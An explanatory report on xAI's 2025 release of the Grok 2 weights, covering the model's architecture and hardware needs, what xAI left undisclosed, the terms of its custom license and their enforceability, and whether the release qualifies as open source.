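# xAI's August 2025 release of the Grok 2.5 weights and the Grok 2 Community License

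## What did xAI release in August 2025?

Grok is a family of language models that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, built for its chatbot of the same name. On 23 August 2025, Musk announced on the social network X that Grok 2.5, "our best model last year", was now open source and that Grok 3 would follow in about six months, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Elon Musk’s xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. Anyone could download the files from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

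Those files hold the model's weights. A language model is a very long calculation that takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The architecture fixes the order of the steps, and the weights are the numbers used in them. Training adjusts billions of these numbers repeatedly until the predictions improve. Anyone who has the weights and knows the architecture has a working model. Developers call a model "open weights" when anyone can download its weights, regardless of what else the maker withholds or what the license forbids. Engadget's *You can now download and tweak Grok 2.5 for yourself* mistakenly described the upload as Grok's "source code", when it was almost entirely numbers.

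A person who uses Grok through a website sends text to xAI's computers and gets text back, so xAI can change the model overnight, refuse a request, or retire the model. According to *Grok-2 (1212)*, a listing by LLM Gateway, which resells access to models, the December 2024 version of Grok 2 was retired on 15 September 2025, about three weeks after Musk's post. The shutdown could not affect the downloaded weights, which run without xAI's servers. People who have the weights can also run the model offline, inspect the intermediate numbers it computes while composing an answer, and change the model.

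The usual way to change it is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data to alter its behavior. A law firm might fine-tune a general chatbot on its own contracts, at a small fraction of the cost of training a model from nothing. Distillation runs the other way: the developer trains a different model on the first one's outputs, so that the second acquires some of the first one's abilities. Customers of an online service can distill too, since they only need outputs, but the holder of the weights pays no fee per question, has no account for xAI to close, and sees the probability that the model gave to every possible next token. (xAI's license forbids distilling Grok 2 into other general-purpose models.)

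### The files and the machines they need

According to xAI's *Grok 2* page on Hugging Face, the download should contain 42 files and total approximately 500 GB. xAI warns of download errors and advises users to retry until it works. The model is "post-trained", meaning that after it learned to continue text from an enormous collection of writing, xAI trained it to answer as an assistant. Users therefore have to put their questions in the chat format it expects. xAI recommends running the model with SGLang, a free program for serving large models, on eight GPUs (the processors that do most AI computing) with more than 40 GB of memory each.

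The page doesn't give the number of parameters (individual weights), so users estimated it. In the Hugging Face discussion *What do we know about the architecture so far?*, which amgadhasan opened, one reply estimated 250 billion from the file size alone, and another guessed 260 billion, with 30 billion in use at a time. A third noticed that the configuration file referred to the architecture of Grok-1, xAI's 2024 release, and concluded that Grok 2 had the same 314 billion parameters. kimjohn's *Parameter Scale of Grok-2* went through the model component by component and arrived at the figure that became accepted, 269,515,497,472 parameters, of which about 115 billion are used to produce each token.

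The difference between those two numbers comes from a design called mixture of experts. Each layer of a standard language model has an attention part, which carries information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately and holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model has several feed-forward blocks, called "experts", in a layer, and a small router picks a few of them to run for each token. Each of Grok 2's 64 layers has eight experts, of which the router picks two, and one larger feed-forward block that runs for every token.

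| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | Used for each token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Tables that convert tokens to numbers and back | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Attention | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Always-on feed-forward blocks | 51.5 | 51.5 |
| Experts | 206.2 | 51.5 |
| Total | 269.5 | about 115 |

The attention row differs from kimjohn's post, which gives 8.8 billion because of a multiplication error. The matrix sizes in the same post give 9.7 billion, and the parts add up to the total only with that figure.

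At 16 bits (two bytes) each, the model's 269.5 billion parameters take up 539 GB. This equals 502 binary gigabytes (2<sup>30</sup> bytes each), the unit many computers display, which explains the stated size of "approximately 500 GB". The launch command on xAI's page sets SGLang to run the model at 8 bits per parameter, which halves the total to about 270 GB, or 34 GB on each of eight GPUs.

Each GPU also needs memory for the record that attention keeps of every earlier token. Based on kimjohn's matrix sizes, each token adds 2 × 1,024 × 64 = 131,072 numbers to that record. At 16 bits per number, a conversation of the maximum length (131,072 tokens) needs another 34 GB, or a little over 4 GB per GPU. That brings the total to 38 GB per GPU before any other overhead, which fits well with xAI's recommendation of more than 40 GB, though xAI does not explain how it arrived at that figure.

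Eight such GPUs are data-center equipment, but rounding the weights more coarsely lets a determined hobbyist run the model. Unsloth, which publishes compressed versions of open models, offers a version in its *Grok 2* guide that uses roughly 3 bits per parameter and takes 118 GB. It runs on a single Mac with 128 GB of memory at five or more tokens a second, and Unsloth reports minimal loss of accuracy.

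Grok 2 still takes a lot of computation to run for its size. *LLM Architecture Evolution* (jianyuh, 2025) lists the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 at 671 billion parameters, with 37 billion used per token, and Meta's Llama 4 at 400 billion, with 17 billion used per token. Grok 2 uses about 43 percent of its parameters on every token, while DeepSeek V3 uses under 6 percent. Grok 2 therefore needs about three times as much arithmetic per token as DeepSeek V3, despite having less than half as many parameters. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes Grok 2's few large experts as an older trend and reports that DeepSeek V3 has 256 small experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and uses nine at a time, one of which is always on.

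### Grok 2 or Grok 2.5?

Musk wrote "Grok 2.5", but his post linked to a repository named grok-2, according to a copy of the post in *xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5*, a thread on the forum Tildes. On the repository page, xAI describes the contents as "Grok 2, a model trained and used at xAI in 2024". lmzheng added that sentence and the license notice in a later edit, *Update README.md*. Before then, the page had consisted of instructions for use.

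"Grok 2" and "Grok 2.5" refer to the same download. The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model* reported both names without reconciling them, and Unsloth treats them as synonyms. It is less clear which version of Grok 2 this is, because the download page gives a year but no month and doesn't connect the files to a particular version of the online service. xAI offered a distinct December 2024 version to paying developers, so the model changed at least once that year. "2.5" may have been Musk's name for a late update, but that is a guess.

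### What xAI left out

The *Grok 2* entry in the European Open Source AI Index, a database supported by the Dutch Research Council, reports finding no information about the training data and no training code, scientific paper, preprint or datasheet. The model card, where a developer would normally describe a model's training, abilities and limits, contains only usage information.

They also found no base weights, meaning the weights before post-training. For Grok-1, in March 2024, xAI had released only the base model. It had also disclosed more about that model. Willison recorded in *Grok-1 code and model weights release* that xAI gave the model's size (314 billion parameters), the share of weights active on each token (25 percent) and the month of training, and released both weights and code under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license. xAI disclosed almost as little about the training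 data then as in 2025, saying little more than that it was "a large amount of text data."

The missing description meant that other people had to spend more time getting the model to work. Volunteers adapted llama.cpp, a free program for running language models on ordinary computers, to Grok 2. Their notes in llama.cpp's *model : add grok-2 support* include "unsure if sequence is right" on one change and "still not working" on another. They eventually succeeded. xAI had at least made sure that SGLang, another public program, could run the model from the start, but that was a poor substitute for a document explaining the model.

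xAI's page has no safety evaluations either: no measurements of how readily the model helps with weapons or cyberattacks, and no mention of outside testers. This gap matters more for downloadable weights than for a website. xAI can correct a hosted model when a problem turns up, but it cannot recall copies, and anyone with enough hardware can try to fine-tune away the refusals that post-training put in.

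The best-known measure of such disclosure, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), does not cover this release. It scored 13 companies on 100 indicators and gave xAI 14 points, tied for last with the image-generation company Midjourney. The average was about 40, and IBM scored 95. Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, which lists xAI's result on each indicator, assesses Grok 3, so it records that xAI does not release weights. Even for this newer model, xAI got no points for any of the twelve indicators on acquiring data, none for code, and none for evaluating risks, so Grok 2's age does not fully explain the company's silence about it.

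Other developers also withhold information about their data. Wan and colleagues found that three of the most influential developers of open models, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, averaged only 30 points. DeepSeek does publish papers on how its models work, however, while xAI released none with Grok 2. The nonprofit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is at the other extreme. It publishes its training data as well as its weights, and describes releasing weights as "only one part" of its open work (Ai2, 2026).

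xAI has since disclosed a little more about newer models. xAI's *Public summary of training content for Grok 4.5* lists broad categories of material, among them web pages that its own crawler collected and datasets from third parties. The European index's entry for Grok 2, in a version from April 2026, still had no information about data.

### Rivals, uptake and research

By August 2025 Grok 2 was an old model with many competitors. OpenAI had just released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Jiang's *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China* named Alibaba and DeepSeek as the leaders in open models (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which ran the article). Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months* put four Chinese models, Qwen 3, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, in front. According to Raschka, GLM-4.5, which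 anyone could download, scored only slightly below Grok 4, then xAI's newest model, on an average of 12 benchmarks. Anyone who just wanted a strong model to run at home or at work had little reason to pick Grok 2.

Grok 2 has since fallen further behind other open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Grok-2* page gives the model a score of 131 on an index that combines more than 45 benchmarks. A later edition of the index puts two open-weight models from 2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at about 153 and 150.

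Uptake has been modest. In August 2026 the Hugging Face page showed 7,813 downloads over the previous month, though the monthly count varies and was 9,066 at another time. The page also listed seven fine-tuned versions and ten quantizations (copies with the numbers rounded to save memory), including Unsloth's. None of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered the model, although 92 users had asked for it. By July 2026 the page for xAI's *Grok 2* in Dell's catalog of models for its servers was labeled "deprecated". The model's age, hardware requirements and license could each explain the low numbers, but the counts don't show how much each contributed.

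Researchers have better reasons to want the weights than ordinary users do. Most open-weight models were meant for release from the beginning, and Raschka suspects that OpenAI built gpt-oss specifically for that. Grok 2 was xAI's flagship product in 2024, which makes it "a rare look at a real production system". Raschka studied its design, and one detail that stood out was the always-on feed-forward block. Others could trace which experts activate for which kinds of text, measure how much each step of rounding reduces accuracy, or test how much fine-tuning it takes to remove the model's refusals. An audit of its political slant would also be repeatable, because the weights, unlike a hosted chatbot, don't change from month to month. The license permits such research free of charge, as The Decoder reported.

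Other studies need the base weights or the training data, which xAI did not release. Without the base weights, nobody outside xAI can compare the model before and after post-training to see where a behavior came from. They also can't check whether a benchmark question was in the training data, so they can't tell whether a right answer reflects ability or earlier exposure to the question.

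## What does the license allow and forbid?

Grok 2 is covered by a license that xAI wrote itself. On the download page, xAI still calls it the Grok 2 Community License Agreement, but the text dated 4 November 2025 is titled the xAI Community License Agreement (xAI, 2025). It has nine short sections, and people accept it by downloading, changing or using the files.

### Permissions and conditions

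The license lets people use, copy, modify and redistribute the model worldwide for free. Section 2(a) puts no special condition on research and other non-commercial uses, although the rest of the license still applies to them. Contrary to some press reports, companies may also use the model commercially if they and their affiliates follow xAI's acceptable use policy, a separate page of conduct rules on its website. The license does not cap revenue or the number of users. A company can sell a fine-tuned Grok 2 on the same condition as the original, so Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5, But License Restrictions Spark Debate* was misleading when it described the license as "limiting commercial derivatives". Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025) was more accurate. It reported "tightly controlled commercial" use two days after Musk's announcement, so the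 August version of the license evidently allowed some commercial use as well.

The license doesn't define "affiliates," but xAI's contracts with business customers use the word for any company that controls the customer, that the customer controls, or that has the same owner. If it means the same here, misconduct by one subsidiary of a large company could end its sister companies' commercial rights.

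Anyone who passes the model on, or sells a product that contains it, must include the license and a copyright notice and prominently display "Powered by xAI". They must also supply their own safety measures, including filters and human oversight suited to the use. xAI provides the files "as is" and caps its liability at $100. If a novelist or a newspaper claims that the weights contain their work, the user is responsible for dealing with the claim.

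The license ends automatically when a user breaks it, and the user must then stop using the model and delete every copy, including modified ones. It also ends for anyone who sues any person or company claiming that Grok 2 infringes a copyright, patent or other intellectual property, unless the suit answers one that the other side filed first. A publisher that runs Grok 2 in its newsroom would therefore lose its license if it sued xAI over training data. xAI could also revoke the license of users who obey every rule, because the license is "revocable" and xAI did not limit the grounds for revoking it or promise notice. Texas law governs the agreement, and disputes go to the courts of Tarrant County.

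### The no-training clause

Section 2(b) forbids using the model, its derivatives or its outputs "to train, create, or improve any foundational, large language, or general-purpose AI models". This covers distillation, and "improve" is broad enough to cover less direct help, such as having Grok 2 grade another model's answers during training. The ban does not extend to all AI models, although Techzine's *xAI makes Grok 2.5 open source* described it as covering "other AI models" in general. A company could use Grok 2's answers to train a spam filter, which is neither a language model nor general-purpose. It is less clear whether the ban covers a small language model built for a single task, since the license does not define the types of model it lists.

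The clause has an exception for fine-tuning xAI's own model. In August the exception covered fine-tuning "of Grok 2", according to a comment in *xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5* that quoted the clause. By November it covered fine-tuning "of xAI Materials", meaning anything that xAI puts under this license. The change doesn't affect someone who has only Grok 2. But if xAI released another model on the same terms, the new wording would appear to let people fine-tune that model on Grok 2's answers.

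The November text also contradicts itself. In section 4, xAI wrote that the agreement "does not impose any restrictions or obligations with respect to any use" of the model's outputs, or to modifying or sharing them. Training a new model on the outputs is a use of them, so section 4, read literally, conflicts with the restriction in section 2(b).

xAI could argue that courts read a contract as a whole and try to give every word some effect. If section 4 means exactly what it appears to mean, the word "outputs" in section 2(b) does nothing. A specific ban also normally prevails over a general statement, and section 4 is mostly about ownership, so a judge might take it to mean only that xAI makes no claim to users' outputs. The literal reading has another awkward result. Section 5 requires every user to follow the acceptable use policy, which restricts what people do with outputs, and xAI can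 hardly have meant to cancel those rules too.

A user could reply that "any use" is about as clear as contract language gets, and that "this Agreement" includes section 2(b). The ban would also keep much of its force without the word "outputs", since a lab still couldn't build a new model from the weights themselves. Courts sometimes resolve an ambiguity against the party that drafted the contract, and xAI alone drafted this one, but Texas courts apply that rule only when other methods of interpretation fail. xAI probably has the better argument because its reading gives both sections some effect, but the clause would be a weak basis for a lawsuit.

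It is unclear whether the contradiction dates from the release. The August clause already covered outputs, but the comment that preserves that clause includes nothing from section 4.

### A policy that can change

The license cites the acceptable use policy by web address, without a date or version, and xAI has since rewritten the page at that address. The version effective 2 January 2025 (xAI, 2025) is short, with three headings that the license repeats: comply with the law, do not harm people or property, and respect guardrails and don't mislead. It has no rules about competitors.

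The version in effect from 14 August 2026, which xAI published under its new name as SpaceXSI (2026), is much longer and does contain the reported rule about rivals. Users may not use the service or its output to develop, or help anyone develop, machine learning models or any other products that compete with xAI, "whether directly or indirectly". xAI placed this rule under "Comply with the law", although competing with xAI is legal. It may have introduced the rule in a version between these two. xAI's *Terms of Service* (2025) for businesses, dated two months before the Grok 2 release, already forbade customers to train their models on its output or to use the service to help develop a competing product.

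A company that downloaded the weights in 2025 can argue that it agreed only to the policy as it stood then. xAI can write a contract that covers later changes, since the business edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) binds customers to the policy "as it may be updated from time to time", but the license for the weights has no such wording. xAI could answer that the license links to a live page, which includes a notice that its policies will evolve.

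The policy's scope is a bigger obstacle for xAI. The policy applies to "anyone using our Service". The consumer edition of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) defines the service as Grok, Grokipedia (xAI's online encyclopedia) and its other services for individuals, together with associated software and websites. A copy of Grok 2 on a university's own computers is not an xAI service in any ordinary sense. xAI could object that, on this reading, the license requires people to follow a policy that never applies to them, so a court should treat the weights as the service. But then the rest of the 2026 list would apply too, and it forbids copying, modifying and distributing the service, all of which the license expressly permits for the weights.

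The rule about rivals therefore probably doesn't apply to people who only downloaded the weights, but a business can't be sure of that. If the rule did apply, a company that sold a general chatbot built on Grok 2 would break it just by competing with Grok.

### Four cases

A university that studies the weights may publish its findings and post a modified model with the required notices. Its main worry is safety research, because the acceptable use policy forbids circumventing safeguards without xAI's consent. Section 2 makes the policy a condition of commercial use only, but section 5 binds everyone to it. An experiment that fine-tunes away the model's refusals arguably circumvents a safeguard. Henderson and Lemley (2025) report in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, a law review article, that Meta has a similar rule for its Llama 3.2 model, and they warn that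 such terms can deter good-faith researchers without stopping people who mean harm. A cautious university would ask xAI for written permission.

A firm that fine-tunes Grok 2 on insurance claims and sells the result is also within the license, as long as it and its affiliates follow the policy. It must label the product "Powered by xAI" but gets no other right to xAI's trademarks, so it shouldn't call the product "Grok for Insurance". However, xAI could revoke the license after the firm has built a business on it. The firm also needs xAI's consent to transfer the license to a buyer, while xAI may transfer its side of the agreement freely. Under the 2025 business terms, xAI promised to defend paying customers against many intellectual property claims, but a firm that uses the weights has to defend itself.

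A lab might have Grok 2 answer a million questions and train a new general-purpose model on the answers. Section 2(b) forbids this, and the lab's best defense under the license is section 4. If that defense failed, the lab would have to delete Grok 2 and its "derivatives", another word the license doesn't define. xAI might claim that the new model is a derivative, but the lab could point out that section 2(b) lists derivatives and outputs separately, which suggests that a model made only from outputs isn't a derivative. Section 2(b) would not stop the lab from using the answers to fine-tune Grok 2 itself.

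Finally, a stranger might find those million answers on a public website and train a model on them. The stranger never downloaded Grok 2 or accepted the license, and a contract binds only the people who agreed to it. Whoever posted the answers may not have broken the license either, since section 4 allows sharing. Henderson and Lemley think a company might have a claim against a user who worked with an outsider to get around the terms, but they doubt that this would cover many real cases. Even if courts enforce the no-training clause exactly as written, it therefore leaves a large gap for outsiders who train on posted answers.

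### Could xAI enforce the no-training clause?

Copyright would be xAI's strongest basis for enforcing its terms. It binds everyone, including people who never agreed to the license, and a user who breaks the conditions of a copyright license can become an infringer. But Henderson and Lemley argue that AI companies probably own no copyright in either outputs or weights. For outputs, they rely on the US Copyright Office, which requires a human author and compares a prompt to instructions given to a commissioned artist. If anyone is the author of an output, it is more likely the user than the company.

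Henderson and Lemley make a similar argument about weights. Developers choose the data and the training method, but an automatic process sets the individual numbers. Copyright also doesn't protect a procedure or a method of operation, and weights are arguably one of these. One objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary program, even though people can't read that either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of something a programmer wrote, while nobody wrote the weights. Their answer is persuasive, but no court has ruled on it yet.

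xAI could own the copyright in any software it supplies with a model, but that wouldn't help much here. The Grok 2 download is nearly all numbers, and the llama.cpp volunteers wrote their own code to run it.

If the weights have no copyright, xAI would have to rely on contract law and first show that the user agreed to the terms. According to Henderson and Lemley, courts generally enforce terms that people must click to accept, and most also enforce terms that a website displays conspicuously enough. A federal appeals court has refused to enforce terms that were merely posted somewhere on a site. Meta makes people accept its license before they download Llama from the official source. xAI's page for Grok 2 shows no such step. It gives a command for downloading the files and, further down, a link to the license. A lab with lawyers would struggle to deny knowing about the terms, especially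 if its product carried the "Powered by xAI" label, but a hobbyist might find it easier. Denying the agreement is safe only if the weights have no copyright, because otherwise the user needs the license to copy them legally.

xAI would then face preemption, the doctrine that federal law overrides conflicting state law. Contracts are a matter of state law, and federal copyright law overrides state-law rights that amount to copyright under another name. Courts disagree about when a contract creates such a right. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a contract between two parties is different in kind, because it binds only those who agree to it. Many courts follow that decision. In 2022 an appeals court in New York went the other way, when the lyrics site Genius accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. Genius didn't own the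 lyrics, and the court held that it couldn't use a contract to control their copying. Henderson and Lemley consider this almost exactly the situation of a company that tries to stop distillation.

Another precedent that could hurt xAI comes from a lawsuit by Musk's social network, X. It sued Bright Data, a company that had collected and sold public posts, for breaking X's terms of use. In 2024 a federal judge in California held that copyright law overrode the claims based on scraping and selling the data, and wrote that X would "entrench its own private copyright system". That ruling doesn't bind a court in Texas, where precedent is mixed. The federal appeals court that covers Texas held in 1988 that copyright law overrode a state law enforcing a contractual ban on decompiling software (working backward from a program to its code). But a survey that Henderson and Lemley cite lists the same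 court among those that generally let contracts stand.

Henderson and Lemley conclude that bans on competing are the AI terms courts are least likely to enforce. They also accept that courts may enforce some terms when the user really did agree to them, especially courts that follow *ProCD*. The lab in the third case fits that description fairly well, so xAI's claim against it would be weak but not hopeless.

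xAI would also have to find out about the breach. It can monitor accounts on its own website, but it can't see what people do with Grok 2 on their own machines. A resemblance between two models can raise suspicion, as it did when people accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of training its R1 model on answers from OpenAI's o1. A model trained on Grok 2's answers might even call itself Grok. But it could have picked that up from the hosted chatbot or from posts on the public web, where anyone can find Grok's answers. Proof would probably have to come from the lab's own records, through an insider or a court order. Even then, Henderson and Lemley expect the damages to be hard to calculate.

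Lemley and Henderson knew of no model maker that had gone to court to enforce terms like these, though their article predates the Grok 2 release and so can't show whether xAI has done so since. They suggest that companies may hold back because AI developers train on other people's websites, often against those sites' terms, and would look hypocritical in court. SpicyIP's *Discussing Lemley and Henderson's "The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use"* (2025) opens with this point. Musk's companies face a further risk, because X wants courts to enforce its terms against scrapers, and a defeat for xAI over Grok 2 could strengthen the precedent against X.

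The clause can still influence people without a lawsuit, because companies avoid litigation even when they expect to win and many AI researchers treat such terms as binding. Later legal scholarship has therefore considered how courts and lawmakers should handle AI contracts. *Shadow Derivatives* (McCabe, 2026) offers courts a framework for contracts that determine who benefits from what AI systems learn. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) sees limited potential in better consent procedures. It proposes voiding problematic terms and penalizing companies for the cumulative use of terms they cannot enforce.

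## Was it open source?

Grok 2 was not open source in the sense software developers usually mean. The argument over the label confused what xAI released with what it let people do with the release. These are separate questions, because a developer could publish a model's weights, training code and data under a license that forbids commercial use, or publish only the weights and let people use them however they like. Grok 2 fell short on both counts, but more clearly on its license.

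### The two definitions

The usual standard for open source is the Open Source Definition, which the nonprofit Open Source Initiative (OSI) maintains and explains in *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006). The sixth of its ten criteria matters most here. It forbids a license from stopping anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research. OSI's main aim was to prevent "license traps" that keep companies from using open source commercially. The fifth criterion forbids discrimination against any person or group.

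The second criterion requires a program to come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. It is unclear what the equivalent would be for a language model, because weights aren't source code, yet developers change a model by fine-tuning them directly.

In October 2024, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) tried to settle what "open source" means for AI by publishing a separate Open Source AI Definition. Under this definition, an AI system is open source only if people can use, study, modify and share it for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The data itself can stay private if the developer can't legally share it, as with medical records. OSI applies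 the same requirements to anyone who calls only the weights open source, so xAI couldn't avoid them by saying it meant only the weights.

### How Grok 2 measures up

The no-training clause alone disqualifies Grok 2 under the older definition, because it largely rules out a field of endeavor, building general-purpose AI models. The acceptable use policy adds more restrictions. Even the requirement to obey export laws breaks OSI's rules, because an open-source license may remind users of such laws but may not make them license terms. Since xAI can revoke the license, users also have no secure right to keep using the model.

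The European Open Source AI Index notes that the Open Source Initiative does not recognize the Grok 2 Community License as open. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licenses, classifies it as "Proprietary Free".

Grok 2 also fails the AI definition because xAI published neither its training code nor a description of its training data. A better license would not have fixed that. Grok-1 was released under Apache 2.0, which the Open Source Initiative (OSI) approves, and apparently still failed. OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists "Grok" among the models that failed when volunteers tried out the new definition on existing models. OSI didn't specify the version or the reason, but Grok-1 was the only Grok model that anyone could download at the time, so the reason was presumably the missing data and code.

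Not everyone accepts that a model needs all this to be open source. OSI itself concedes that practitioners don't necessarily use the original training data when they modify a model, and someone who wants to fine-tune Grok 2 needs only the weights and some new data. If releasing the weights is enough, Grok-1 was open source. Other critics think OSI asks for too little and should require developers to publish all their training data. OSI answers that this would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, because so much data can't legally be shared again. Grok 2 doesn't qualify under any of these standards, because even if weights alone are enough, the no-training clause restricts how people can use them.

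### The critics

Tim Kellogg, an AI engineer, described the license as "custom with some anti-competitive terms", as quoted in *Elon Musk says xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5* (Ha, 2025) the day after Musk's announcement. The license is custom, and "anti-competitive" fits its no-training clause. Almost anyone can use Grok 2, but the clause bars them from using it to build the kind of product that xAI sells. This does not show that xAI broke competition law, which is a separate question from whether the release counts as open source.

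Steven Vaughan-Nichols made the fullest case against the label in a ZDNET article, *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell* (2025). He accused Musk of "open-washing", or claiming the prestige of open source without meeting its standards, and gave three grounds:

- Commercial users have to follow xAI's acceptable use policy.
- The license forbids using the model to train other general-purpose models.
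- The license ends if the user files certain kinds of lawsuit.

The first two are sound, because both limit what people may do with the model. Stefano Maffulli, OSI's executive director, told Vaughan-Nichols that any limit on the field of use makes a license incompatible with the Open Source Definition. He cited Ai2's Olmo 2 and Molmo as models that comply with both definitions.

The third ground is weaker, because none of OSI's ten criteria mentions lawsuits and Apache 2.0 also has a litigation clause, though users lose less under it. Under the Apache Software Foundation's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), someone who sues over patents in the software loses only the patent rights that came with it and keeps the copyright permission to copy and modify it. A copyright suit doesn't affect the user's rights under the license. Under xAI's license, either kind of suit ends the user's rights to the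 whole model. xAI's clause is milder in that it exempts countersuits, which Apache's does not. Vaughan-Nichols was right that the clause is harsh, but it would be a poor argument without the other two grounds.

xAI can revoke users' rights to Grok 2. Apache 2.0, by contrast, is irrevocable, as Tech Newsday noted in its own comparison. xAI's license is also lopsided, because anyone who sends the company feedback or suggestions grants it an irrevocable right to use them.

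Vaughan-Nichols also quoted a commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, who objected even to the phrase "open weights" and preferred "weights-available" because the license restricts use. That term is arguably more precise, and it resembles "source-available", which describes software whose code people can read but not freely use. But "open weights" has a looser meaning in common use. Gabriel Toscano of Duke University, in *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (Toscano, 2025), a talk on OSI's website, used it for models whose trained parameters are accessible. He kept "open source" for those that also provide code, data and the freedoms to use, study, modify and share.

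The evidence on whether the "open-washing" label was fair is mixed. xAI's download page does not call the model open source, but Musk did, in a post that reached far more people than the license. xAI had also used a real open-source license for Grok-1 seventeen months earlier, so the company knew the difference. None of this proves that Musk meant to mislead anyone, and people in AI use "open" carelessly. Toscano collected data on about 20,000 models from Hugging Face and found that nearly 60 percent of those labeled "open" had no license at all. The press was no more careful. Jiang wrote that xAI had "open-sourced" the model, and The Decoder called it an "open model".

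Even Vaughan-Nichols applied a looser standard to Grok's rivals, recommending Mistral, Phi-2, BLOOM and gpt-oss as more open projects. OSI's volunteers had already found that Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral did not meet the AI definition, and thought BLOOM would probably pass only if its license changed.

### Other models and their terms

| Model | What the developer released | License | Main limits on use |
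|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 (March 2024) | Base weights and code | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Grok 2 (August 2025) | Post-trained weights | xAI's own | No training of other general-purpose models; acceptable use policy |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss (August 2025) | Weights | Apache 2.0 | None |
| Meta's Llama 3 (2024) | Weights | Meta's own | Cap at 700 million users; limits on competing uses |
| Ai2's Olmo 2 (2024) | Weights, training code and data | Open source, according to Maffulli | None |
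| Moonshot's Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Weights | Moonshot's own | Large sellers of model access need a separate agreement |

Only Olmo 2 does well on both what was released and the license terms. Grok-1 and gpt-oss have a proper open-source license, but their developers withhold the training data. They would satisfy someone who cares about permissions, but not someone who wants to know how the models were made. Grok 2 falls short on both, as does Llama 3, whose license also requires products to carry Meta's branding, according to Tech Newsday.

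Developers continued to use custom licenses after Grok 2. One example is Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was one of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) reports that a company selling access to AI models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates have taken in more than $20 million over twelve months. Moonshot's license for the earlier Kimi K2 required only that very large users display the model's name. The newsletter Interconnected called the new threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models exceeds it.

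A big cloud company can sell access to Grok 2 if it follows xAI's policy, but it needs Moonshot's agreement to sell access to K3. The two companies differed more in how they described their releases. Willison notes that Moonshot consistently says "open weight" and never "open source". Most of the criticism would not have applied if Musk had done the same.

### The case for xAI

xAI could have retired Grok 2 without releasing anything. Instead, it gave away a former flagship model that, as even Vaughan-Nichols acknowledged, people can run, study and modify. For a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers, the no-training clause may never matter.

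xAI can also say that its restrictions are ordinary. OpenAI's terms forbid customers to build competing models from its outputs, according to Particle News. A company that spent heavily on training a model has an obvious reason not to want a rival to copy its abilities cheaply.

This is a decent defense of the license, but it doesn't justify calling Grok 2.5 open source. OpenAI's restriction applies to a service it runs on its own computers, which it doesn't call open source. OpenAI released gpt-oss 18 days before Musk's announcement, under a license that lets anyone train other models on the outputs. It also called the release "open weights", a more modest term than "open source", in the title of *Open weights and AI for all* (2025).

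The comparison is more awkward because of Musk's own complaints about OpenAI, which he co-founded and left in 2018. At the Qatar Economic Forum in May 2025, he attacked it for becoming a "for‑profit company that is closed source", Tech Newsday reported. OpenAI's best models were closed, as was xAI's newest model, Grok 4. But the weights OpenAI released that August came with far fewer restrictions than the ones xAI released.

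Musk testified on 30 April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, that xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026). That is roughly what xAI's own license forbids others to do with Grok 2. WIRED's *Elon Musk Seemingly Admits xAI Has Used OpenAI’s Models* reports that he first replied that AI companies generally do this, then said "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked if that meant yes. Neither report identifies which versions of Grok were involved, so the testimony doesn't establish that Grok 2 learned from OpenAI's models, though it does make it harder for xAI to present its no-training clause as a matter of principle.

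### What the label changes

The label matters little to someone experimenting at home, but more to companies. A company that already allows Apache 2.0 software knows what that license permits, but it would have to pay a lawyer to read a custom one. In a blog post collected in *7 posts tagged “janky-licenses”*, Willison wrote in April 2025 that Llama's license was limiting enough to be the deciding factor for using something else. By the time xAI released Grok 2, strong alternatives with standard licenses were easy to find. Willison noted in July 2025 that Alibaba's Qwen models used Apache 2.0 and Z.ai's used MIT, another permissive open-source license.

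The "open source" label matters most to people who build models. The Grok 2 license would not let a lab train a new general-purpose model on Grok 2's answers. The lab could instead use GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, which LLM Gateway's *9 Best Open-Source LLMs in 2026 (Compared)* (2026) lists under the MIT license. Anyone who relied on Musk's description of Grok as "open source" might learn of the restriction only after doing the training.

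The label can also have legal consequences in the European Union. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation for regulators and to supply documentation to businesses that build on the models. Providers outside the EU must also appoint a representative there. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from these duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data.

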